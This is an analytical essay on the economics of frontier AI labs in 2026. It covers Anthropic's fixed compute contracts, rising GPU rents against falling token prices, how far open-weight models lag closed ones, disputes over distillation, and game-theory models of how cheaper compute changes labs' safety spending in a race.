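The timing of the payments matters more than the total. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic owes about $70 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments average about $116 billion a year. The first year's payments would use up all of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, and the later ones would require much more. But the company had about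 $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, so a single bad year would not bankrupt it, though several years of weak growth might.

### Why a lab cannot cut quickly

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its current bills reflect the demand it expected a year or more ago. In the draft prospectus, it said about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, and the Amazon contract has similar terms. It can leave the Microsoft deal only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic told investors it accepts such terms because it expects the supply of compute to limit its growth.

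The SpaceX deal is much more flexible. Under the original agreement of May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and either company could leave on 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). But that means SpaceX could also take back the chips when Anthropic needed them most.

Some contracts become more expensive if a lab's revenue falls short. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover its lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion of interest a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would dilute the other owners more than conversion at the full price. A price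 war that held down Anthropic's revenue could therefore also raise its borrowing costs.

A simple example shows how fixed bills affect the three uses of compute. Suppose a lab earns $100, rents 60 units of compute at $1 each and has $35 of other costs, leaving a surplus of $5. It uses 20 units to serve customers, 35 for capability research and 5 for safety research. The revenue and cost figures are roughly in proportion to Anthropic's accounts for early 2026, but the split between capability and safety research is invented.

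| | Revenue | Compute bill | Surplus | Units serving customers | Units left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $60 | $5 | 20 | 40 |
| Price falls 20%, usage unchanged | $80 | $60 | −$15 | 20 | 40 |
| Price falls 20%, usage rises 25% | $100 | $60 | $5 | 25 | 35 |
| A fifth of customers leave | $80 | $60 | −$15 | 16 | 44 |
| The same, after cancelling 12 units | $80 | $48 | −$3 | 16 | 32 |

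After the price cut, stopping an experiment saves no money, because the lab has to pay for the chips anyway. But each chip it moves from research to serving customers brings in $4 for every $1 of rent, provided customers want enough additional tokens. The lab can restore its revenue by moving 5 units from research to sales. It could take all 5 from safety research, which would end that research, or take them from capability research, which would shrink by a seventh. Cutting capability research might leave the lab with a weaker model the following year. A lab could also limit free access first, although it may lose future customers as a result.

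When customers leave, the lab has 4 idle units that it can't sell, so researchers can use them almost for free. Compute for safety research could then increase even as the company loses money. The lab has to look for savings in salaries, other costs it can still cut, and any contract it can cancel. In the last row, it cancels a fifth of its compute, about the share of Anthropic's $518 billion that was not firm. It gives up the 4 idle units and takes the other 8 from research.

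A lab with fixed contracts is therefore most likely to take chips from research when prices fall and usage grows. Anthropic was in this position for much of 2026, when it had more demand than it could serve.

### When compute gets more expensive

Cost shocks can also make compute more expensive. The price of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to fall considerably as newer chips arrived. By March, customers had reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had charged two or three years earlier, and some tenants sublet parts of their clusters.

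The index comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which SemiAnalysis checks against transactions. This makes it more reliable than advertised prices, which providers seldom change. But SemiAnalysis also helps labs find chips to rent and sells data to investors in the sector, so its forecasts deserve more caution than its measurements.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents mainly to demand. Coding agents, image and video generation, and cheap, popular open-weight models all pushed rents up by increasing demand for chips, and labs had just raised large sums to spend on chips. Labs also kept their older clusters instead of letting other customers have them.

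A memory shortage held back supply at the same time. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and contract prices for two common types were on track in the first quarter of 2026 to be four to five times what they were a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their component costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they expected too little profit from them, and this worsened the shortage of rental chips.

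Power mostly limits how soon a data centre can open. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $0.7 billion at an assumed 8 cents each. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips costs about $12 billion a year to rent at $3 per chip-hour. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total cost by only about 6%, whereas a six-month wait for a grid connection would leave expensive equipment unused for that time.

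Anthropic lists delays from permits, legal challenges and supply problems among its risks. It has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. The Financial Times reported that it also agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not verify the report. In June, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, so connection terms may change while labs wait. Phillips expects the political opposition that appeared in the November elections to raise construction costs further.

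Borrowing costs affect labs even when they borrow little themselves, because their suppliers borrow to buy chips. At first, lenders provided this money readily. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing a plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and Broadcom agreed to support part of it if Anthropic stopped paying.

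By November 2026, credit for weaker borrowers had become much tighter. Waters reports that bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, yielded about 18%. 资本记事 reports that lenders had cut the share of a purchase they would finance from 80% to 50%. A neocloud with $20 million of its own money could buy $100 million of chips before the cut but only $40 million after it. Banks were still preparing a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave because Meta had signed a contract for the capacity, so a customer with good credit can still get data centres built. Anthropic warned investors that some of its partners may fail to raise the money for chips they have promised to supply.

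### Why rents rose while token prices fell

Chip rents rose for much of 2026 even as the price of the tokens that chips produce fell. According to 资本记事, rents for Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose 48% between late August and late November, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million.

The connection between the two is how many tokens a chip produces:

*compute cost per million tokens = hourly rent / millions of tokens produced per hour*

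Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 10 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 30 cents. If the rent rises 48% to $4.44 but the chip produces 30 million tokens an hour, the cost per million falls to about 15 cents. Better software can raise an existing chip's output, and newer chips produce even more. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, could generate 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding models as the previous generation had a year earlier.

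Cheap open-weight models and the price war pushed token prices down, while OpenAI and Anthropic bid up compute rents. Both labs were renting partly for research and for the customers they expected the following year, so the current token price was only one influence on how much they would pay.

A lab renting at the latest prices would need about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip within three months to offset a 48% higher rent and a 49% lower token price. That is a lot to expect from the same B200. But labs had rented most of their capacity earlier under long contracts, and part of the fall in the average token price probably came from cached text and smaller models, which also take less compute.

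SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of recent chips used only to serve paying customers. Scarce capacity available at short notice costs up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, so serving customers can be profitable even at that price. Phillips therefore goes too far when he describes the gap between what AI costs to create and what companies can charge for it as already "underwater". However, labs pay the same rent for computing capacity used in research, which brings in no revenue until later.

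Anthropic's company-wide revenue per dollar spent on compute fell in the third quarter of 2026. It had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) gives third-quarter compute costs of about $10 billion and revenue of almost $17 billion, or about $1.70 per dollar of compute.

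Short-term compute was an important reason for Anthropic's $567 million operating loss that quarter. On SemiAnalysis' figures, the most expensive short-term capacity costs roughly four times as much as capacity under long contracts, which costs about $3 per chip-hour. If Anthropic had paid four times the long-term rate, the compute it bought for $5 billion would have cost only $1.25 billion under a long contract. It probably paid less than that rate, but even at twice the long-term rate, the extra cost would have been $2.5 billion. Without that extra cost, Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

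### The November rent cuts

On 25 November 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Sen adds in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that this brought small customers' prices closer to the rates Anthropic and Google already paid. Musk effectively confirmed the cut when he replied that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips. He said rents were still rising for large clusters suited to training, and that SpaceX's average rent was rising too. Because SpaceX rents out the chips, he has an interest in saying this, but his account is consistent with SemiAnalysis' earlier work. At $12 an hour, a gigawatt of capacity would bring in about $48 billion a year, close to the highest price SemiAnalysis had reported large buyers paying for scarce capacity.

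The cut therefore reduced the premium for small buyers and is weaker evidence of a general fall in rents. But 资本记事 reports that transaction prices for three types of Nvidia chip had begun to fall by late November, which may point to a wider decline. Rents had risen so much in the autumn that a few weeks of decline would still leave them high.

Reports that Anthropic let a lease lapse are less reliable. According to Sen, Anthropic had declined to renew a contract with SpaceX for about 50,000 H200 chips, an older model. 资本记事 reports that the chips were returned. But IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites the same SemiAnalysis note and reports only that Anthropic might not renew. SpaceX was offering the chips to new customers from early 2027, which suggests that Anthropic was still renting them in November.

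The lease would also be small compared with Anthropic's payments to SpaceX. At the $5 per chip-hour that SpaceX was asking from new tenants, 50,000 chips would cost about $2.2 billion a year. Anthropic's payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, according to Hindustan Times (2026), or $37 billion a year.

Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts in November that the SpaceX agreements would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. If so, Anthropic would pay roughly $22 billion from December to June, on top of smaller earlier fees, and would never owe most of the $120.5 billion. Musk disputes this and says Anthropic wants to rent much more.

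Even if the executives are right, Anthropic may not need less compute. Its cheaper long-term capacity from Google, Broadcom and Amazon is due to arrive over the next few years, and a growing lab would want to use it to replace expensive short-term rentals. SpaceX also doesn't appear to expect a lasting fall in demand. IT之家 reports that the company plans to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, at a cost of up to $390 billion.

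## How cheaper capability changes the race between developers

A developer can train a stronger model by buying more compute or by using its compute more efficiently. The largest American labs have far more compute than most of their rivals. Efficiency gains are harder to keep private, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and often solve the same problem at about the same time. But even a gain that reaches everyone doesn't necessarily bring the followers closer to the leaders.

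### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. In the paper's example, training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a hobbyist could afford to match the 2017 result, and a developer with $1,000 could train a better model.

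Both effects come from the same change. If a developer invests *i* dollars, hardware converts them into *h(i)* operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

*performance = f(h(i))*

Better chips and better algorithms each let a developer get more performance from any given budget, or reach any given level of performance with a smaller budget.

A worked example can use the illustrative numbers that Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gave in January 2025. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so

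*score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(E × i)*

where *i* is now in millions of dollars and *E* is efficiency, which starts at 1. Suppose a leader spends $100 million, a follower spends $10 million, and someone discovers a method that makes training ten times as efficient.

| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both use the method | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
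| Only the leader uses it | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Only the follower uses it | 60% | 60% | none |
| Both use it and the leader doubles its spending | 86% | 60% | 26 points |
| Both use it, but scores can't exceed 70% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

When both use the method, the follower reaches the leader's old score and the leader moves up to 80%. The gap stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two budgets:

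*gap = 20 × log₁₀(leader's spending / follower's spending)*

The gap closes if performance has a ceiling. In the last row, a second tenfold gain would bring both developers to 70%. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better methods now make little difference. The ceiling can also be practical. Recognising rarer words doesn't improve an app that only has to handle a fixed list of voice commands.

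The gap between a leading developer and a follower widens if the leader increases its budget faster. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. Few smaller developers could raise their spending twentyfold in three years.

An efficiency gain also widens the gap between the leading developer and its rivals if the leader makes it and keeps it secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread eventually, but this can take a long time. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which may give them savings that a rival can't copy from a paper.

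DeepSeek was a follower that published its methods. In the table, a follower that keeps its method secret catches up with the leader. If it publishes, its score remains 60%, but the leader moves 20 points ahead again. The American leaders probably gained less from DeepSeek's methods than the table shows, because they already used some of them, such as low-precision training.

On 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a small-scale version of R1-Zero's training. Mercer and colleagues report that the team used only 8,000 maths problems to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME competition from 16.7% to 33.3%. The team may well have started before R1 came out, since five days is so little time. If so, this was partly parallel discovery rather than imitation.

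### What a lead is worth

Amodei used his curve to argue that efficiency gains don't reduce spending on training. In the example above, the leader could train its old 60% model for $10 million, but Amodei would expect it to spend the full $100 million on an 80% model, because smarter models are so valuable that only a lack of money limits spending on them. By his account, labs often find ways to make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes twice and, rarely, ten times, and they spend all the savings on smarter models. He therefore predicted that American labs would use DeepSeek's methods in training runs that still cost billions of dollars.

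Spending since then fits this argument. Anthropic's compute bill for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the cost of any given level of capability kept falling. Anthropic's spending is weak evidence about other labs, since Amodei runs the company, but the big cloud companies' budgets also grew. Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek, because he sells a competing model and wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips. His argument also depends on investors continuing to fund the next model, and they may not always be willing to.

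Another of Amodei's predictions was less accurate. He thought R1 had arrived at an unusual moment, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that any company with a good base model could make large gains for little money. He expected that moment to pass quickly as the leading companies spent more on the technique. But Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax all released strong open-weight models later in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026.

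Others doubt that a lead is worth much when a cheap model can do the same job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

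That difference is large as a ratio but small compared with an engineer's pay. If the engineer costs $60 an hour, the American model is worth the extra $9.50 as long as it saves about ten minutes of each hour. A lead therefore remains valuable for hard work done by highly paid people, but not for tasks that a cheap model already does well enough. It also remains valuable when customers compete with each other, as in Pilz and colleagues' examples of trading and litigation, where having a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

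A lab's profit also depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to train a model, then earns $300 million a month from it until a cheap equivalent appears, and nothing afterwards. The lab loses $100 million if its lead lasts three months, but makes a profit of $200 million if it lasts four and $1.1 billion if it lasts seven.

The lab's incentive to release early depends on how followers catch up. If a follower will finish an equivalent model on a fixed date, each month the lab waits costs it $300 million. If the follower can catch up only by copying the released model, waiting a month also delays the follower by a month, so the lab keeps its full lead. The lab would still have to worry about other leading labs, which don't need to copy its model.

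### How far open-weight models lag behind

Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The increase may not be real, because the 90% interval for the newer gap runs from 7 to 11 points.

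The four-month lag also comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better, so an open model could count as having caught up even if its score was slightly lower. Requiring a higher score would have made the lag six months. The 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

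The true lag may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their strongest models, so the index can miss part of their lead.

Tests of particular skills mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two recent results, one for cyber skills and one for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with older closed models on its own cyber tests. The estimates are as follows:

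| Skill | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |

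Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking" and put the gap at three to six months, citing Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI's general estimates don't show the gap shrinking. AISI's results support him better, because AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models.

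A model that lags behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. Defenders then have some months to prepare, for instance by using the stronger models to find and fix weaknesses. The extra time helps less in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

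### Why the lag is so short

The followers are surprisingly close behind given how little compute they have. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

There is a similar puzzle in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. If algorithmic efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a developer with an eleventh of the compute should need 16 to 27 months to catch up. But K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, against GPT-5's 150.

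Part of the difference may be measurement error, since Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative and public benchmarks may overstate K2.5's capability. Followers also avoid much of the cost of discovery, because once a leader has shown that a method works, they can skip many of the failed experiments, even if the leader publishes few details. Distillation could cut their costs further.

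### What distillation can copy

Labs commonly use distillation to train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. Mercer and colleagues report that two of DeepSeek's distilled models beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematical reasoning, and that distillation worked better than giving a small model the same reinforcement learning directly.

American labs object when a competitor distils their models without permission. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusation as part of a long-running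 debate about where normal industry practice ends and fraud begins.

These claims are still disputed, and no court has ruled on them. Taboga reports that Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3.

If an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 80 billion tokens, about half a per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little to replace the first stage of training, but copied outputs could still be valuable in the later stages, where a small amount of good data has a large effect.

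Copying may also fail on long tasks. A model that imitates a stronger one learns from the situations that the stronger model gets into. When it makes a mistake of its own, it can end up in a situation for which it has no examples. If it has a probability *ε* of departing from the stronger model's path at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is

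*1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ*

With a 1% chance of a departure at each step, the chance of at least one is about 10% for a task of 10 steps, 63% for 100 steps and over 99% for 500. A model may recover from a departure and still complete the task, but Taboga argues that imitation fails to teach recovery. A model trained with reinforcement learning, by contrast, has practised dealing with the consequences of its own errors.

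A follower can partly avoid this problem by starting with distillation, which means training on outputs copied from another model, and then doing its own reinforcement learning. Distillation can shorten the follower's work. The reinforcement learning still takes additional compute, although DeepSeek reported spending under $300,000 on the final stages of R1.

K3's results suggest that Moonshot did much of this work itself. K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The newsletter Interconnects concludes that any unauthorised distillation contributed relatively little to K3. But the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, where K3 later had its strongest reported results. Distillation may therefore have helped with the skills that mattered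 most, but outsiders can't measure how much.

Closed labs can make their models harder to copy by hiding the step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer. They can also slow down accounts that appear to be extracting data automatically. But competition discourages labs from hiding this reasoning. R1 showed users its full reasoning, and Mercer and colleagues noted growing pressure on OpenAI to do the same.

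### Releases after R1 and Kimi K3

On 27 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 in a post on X and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, which Mercer and colleagues describe as a response to R1.

R1 doesn't appear to have changed the release date of OpenAI's o3-mini. When OpenAI first presented the o3 models on 20 December 2024, it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman posted that the model was ready and would ship in about two weeks. It shipped exactly two weeks later. The full o3 model came out only on 16 April, almost four months after OpenAI first presented it.

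OpenAI also announced Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks, on 2 February 2025. Mercer and colleagues mentioned speculation that R1 would force OpenAI to rush its next release, but thought it was too early to judge. Altman's post is good evidence that he wanted to move faster, but it doesn't identify any release that OpenAI brought forward.

Releases can coincide without one causing the other. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, on the same day as R1 and reported almost the same score on AIME (77.5%, against 79.8% for R1). Neither company could have trained its model in response to the other's launch. They had probably been working on similar ideas, and both may have wanted to finish before the Chinese New Year.

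OpenAI's decision to publish open-weight models is more plausibly a response to R1, because OpenAI had over six months after R1's release to prepare them. It released the gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The larger one scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, well below the 150 scored by GPT-5, the model OpenAI was selling.

It is harder to tell whether K3 influenced the release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic launched the model a few days after K3, and it went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Training a frontier model takes months, so Anthropic must have done nearly all of the work before K3 appeared. K3 could have affected the release date, but Anthropic may already have set it.

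Frontier labs now release models so often that a gap of only a few days between two launches is weak evidence that one was a reaction to the other. Epoch AI's data include new closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta on at least nine days between 5 February and 19 May 2026. On about half the days in that period, at least one of the four was within a week of its next release. If a Chinese lab had launched a model on a random day, an American release would therefore often have followed within a week and looked like a response.

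Some commentators suggest that American labs keep finished models in reserve and release them when a rival catches up. Taboga says that the timing of Opus 5's release is consistent with this, but that no public evidence confirms it. A lab with a finished model in reserve can respond to a rival within days by shortening the remaining preparation, which may include safety testing. It can cut prices even faster. OpenAI cut its prices two weeks after K3's release, although it attributed the cuts to greater efficiency.

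## What formal models predict for safety when compute gets cheaper

A lab that can release a model sooner by testing it less has to weigh the benefit of speed against the added danger. Economists study such choices with game theory by writing down each lab's options and payoffs, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can do better by changing only its own. The results depend on the assumptions, so these models are better at showing which facts matter than at forecasting what labs will do.

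*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. The model has no price for compute, so it can't directly represent a cost shock. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a price for compute.

### A race in which labs buy compute

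In Jensen and colleagues' model, each lab buys compute at a price *w* per unit. It uses *Xₚ* units to make its model more capable and *Xₛ* units to make it safer:

*p = B × Xₚ^β*

*s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)*

Here *p* is the model's performance, not the token price. *B* and *A* measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, and the exponents *β* and *α* measure how much that work benefits from extra compute. If *β* is 0.5, a lab needs four times as much compute to double *p*.

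The lab's safety, *s*, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. If *s* is 19, the odds are 19 to 1, so the lab has a 5% chance of causing one.

The exponent *θ* (theta) measures the safety tax, the extra cost of making a system safe. If performance rises by 1% and the lab does no more safety work, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about *θ* per cent. A high *θ* means stronger models are much harder to make safe. *θ* can be close to zero or negative when customers only want safe products, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

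The labs compete for a prize worth 1. A lab's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance, so a lab with a performance of 60 beats a lab with 40 three times in five. But if any lab causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every lab loses an amount *d*. With *σ* as the probability that no disaster happens, a lab's expected payoff is

*payoff = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − w × (Xₛ + Xₚ)*

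In the basic version, each lab can cause a disaster independently. If two labs are each 95% safe, *σ* is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A lab pays for all of its own safety work, but its rival shares the benefit. When a lab spends on performance, part of its gain comes from reducing its rival's chance of winning. Both labs therefore spend less on safety and more on performance than would be best for them jointly.

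### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

*s = (A / B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)*

If the price of compute halves and a lab keeps spending the same amount of money on each use, it buys twice as much compute for both, and its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Safety falls exactly when *θ* is greater than *α/β*.

If *α* = *β* = 0.5, the threshold is 1. The extra safety compute multiplies *s* by 1.41, and the extra capability compute multiplies *p* by 1.41. At *θ* = 2, the higher performance halves *s*, so *s* falls to about 0.71 times its original value (1.41 × 0.5). At *θ* = 0.5, the higher performance multiplies *s* by only 0.84, so *s* rises to about 1.19 times its original value. To stay equally safe at *θ* = 2, the lab would need four times as much safety compute each time it doubled its capability compute.

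Labs might also change how much they spend when the price falls. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by computing the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values. In all of them, cheaper compute lowered safety for identical labs if and only if *θ* exceeded *α/β*. They describe this as a robust observation and not a proof.

For two identical labs with independent risks, the rule can be derived. Let *u* = 1/(1 + *s*) be each lab's chance of causing a disaster. A lab keeps buying compute for each purpose until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar of expected benefit, which gives

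*spending on safety = σ × α × (½ + d) × u*

*spending on performance = σ × β × [¼ − θ × (½ + d) × u]*

Each lab wins half the time, so it stands to lose ½ + *d* in a disaster. The ¼ comes from the contest, where the gain from a small percentage rise in performance is proportional to *q* × (1 − *q*). Dividing both amounts by *w* gives the units of compute. Putting these into the formula for *s*, and collecting every term that depends on *u* on the left, gives

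*f(u) = A × B^(−θ) × w^(θβ − α)*

*f* falls as *u* rises, at least for the values used here, so a smaller right-hand side means a more dangerous race. A lower price *w* makes the right-hand side smaller when *θβ* > *α*, the same condition as before.

### Capability breakthroughs and price wars

Jensen and colleagues studied changes in the price of compute, but a new training method may make capability cheaper without making safety research cheaper. In the model, this raises *B* and leaves *A* and *w* unchanged, so the right-hand side of the equation shrinks whenever *θ* is above zero, whatever the values of *α* and *β*. This result isn't in their paper, but it follows from their equations. A capability-only breakthrough can therefore lower safety in cases where cheaper chips would raise it, because a lab can use cheaper chips for safety research too.

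The following table gives solutions of the same equation for *α* = *β* = 0.5. Each lab is assumed to start with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and to lose half as much as the original prize was worth if one happens. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Change | Each lab's risk if θ = 0.5 | Each lab's risk if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Compute costs half as much | 4.5% | 5.8% |
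| Same performance takes half the compute | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Same safety work takes half the compute | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| The prize is worth half as much | 4.9% | 3.5% |

A method that halves the compute needed for both kinds of work has the same effect as halving the price of compute. Most real breakthroughs probably fall between the second and third rows, depending on how much they help safety researchers.

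The last row roughly represents a price war that makes market leadership less profitable. Labs have less to win, so they spend less on performance, while a disaster would harm them as much as before. The model therefore predicts that a price war makes labs safer, although it assumes they can always pay for the safety work they want.

In the model, the share of compute spending that goes to safety can rise or fall together with risk. At *θ* = 2, halving the price of compute raises safety's share from 25% to 30%, but risk also rises. Labs put more of their spending into safety because the danger has grown, but not enough to cancel it. At *θ* = 0.5, the share falls from 18% to 16%, and risk falls too. An observer therefore could not conclude from a rising share that a lab was getting safer, or from a falling share that it was neglecting safety.

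### When only one lab gains

Some cost advantages, such as a secret training method or a large discount from a cloud company, go to a single lab. To model this, Jensen and colleagues kept one lab's price of compute fixed and gradually lowered the other's. Unless *θ* was low, the first reductions made a disaster more likely. But as the lowered price approached zero, the probability of a safe outcome rose towards 100%.

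The contest formula helps explain why the size of a lab's lead affects how it uses cheaper compute. When two labs are level, a 1% improvement in performance raises a lab's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. When a lab is nine times as good as its rival, it already has a 90% chance of winning, and the same improvement adds only 0.09 points. A lab that far ahead gains little from more capability, so it can use the cheaper compute for safety. A lab with a small lead still has a strong reason to improve performance.

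This result depends on the size of the prize staying fixed. Jensen and colleagues note that the result may not hold if labs value better AI for its own sake. This qualification is serious if Amodei is right that labs spend all their efficiency savings on smarter models, because a dominant lab might then keep pushing capability as hard as before.

The effect on safety also depends on which lab gets cheaper compute. In one set of calculations, one lab was twice as productive at capability research as its rival, and either could receive compute at half price. If *θ* was fairly high, helping the stronger lab was safer than helping the weaker one, because a wider gap put less pressure on the leader. At still higher values, helping neither was safest. If *θ* was low and both labs could cause a disaster, helping the weaker lab was better, since a lab that falls far behind may cut corners to keep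 competing.

A breakthrough at a follower looks most worrying when the safety tax is high. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months, and a method that eliminated the remaining gap would put more pressure on the leader.

Giving cheap compute to the more cautious lab doesn't always help either. Suppose one lab mistakenly thinks safety is easy, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Helping its more cautious rival is safer if the mistake is large enough, but can make things worse if the two labs' beliefs are closer. Jensen and colleagues also tried defining a cautious lab as one that expects to lose more from a disaster. For many parameter values, it was then safer to help the less cautious lab, because it could race less hard once it was ahead, and the cautious lab would not cut its safety work much to catch up.

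### More labs in the race

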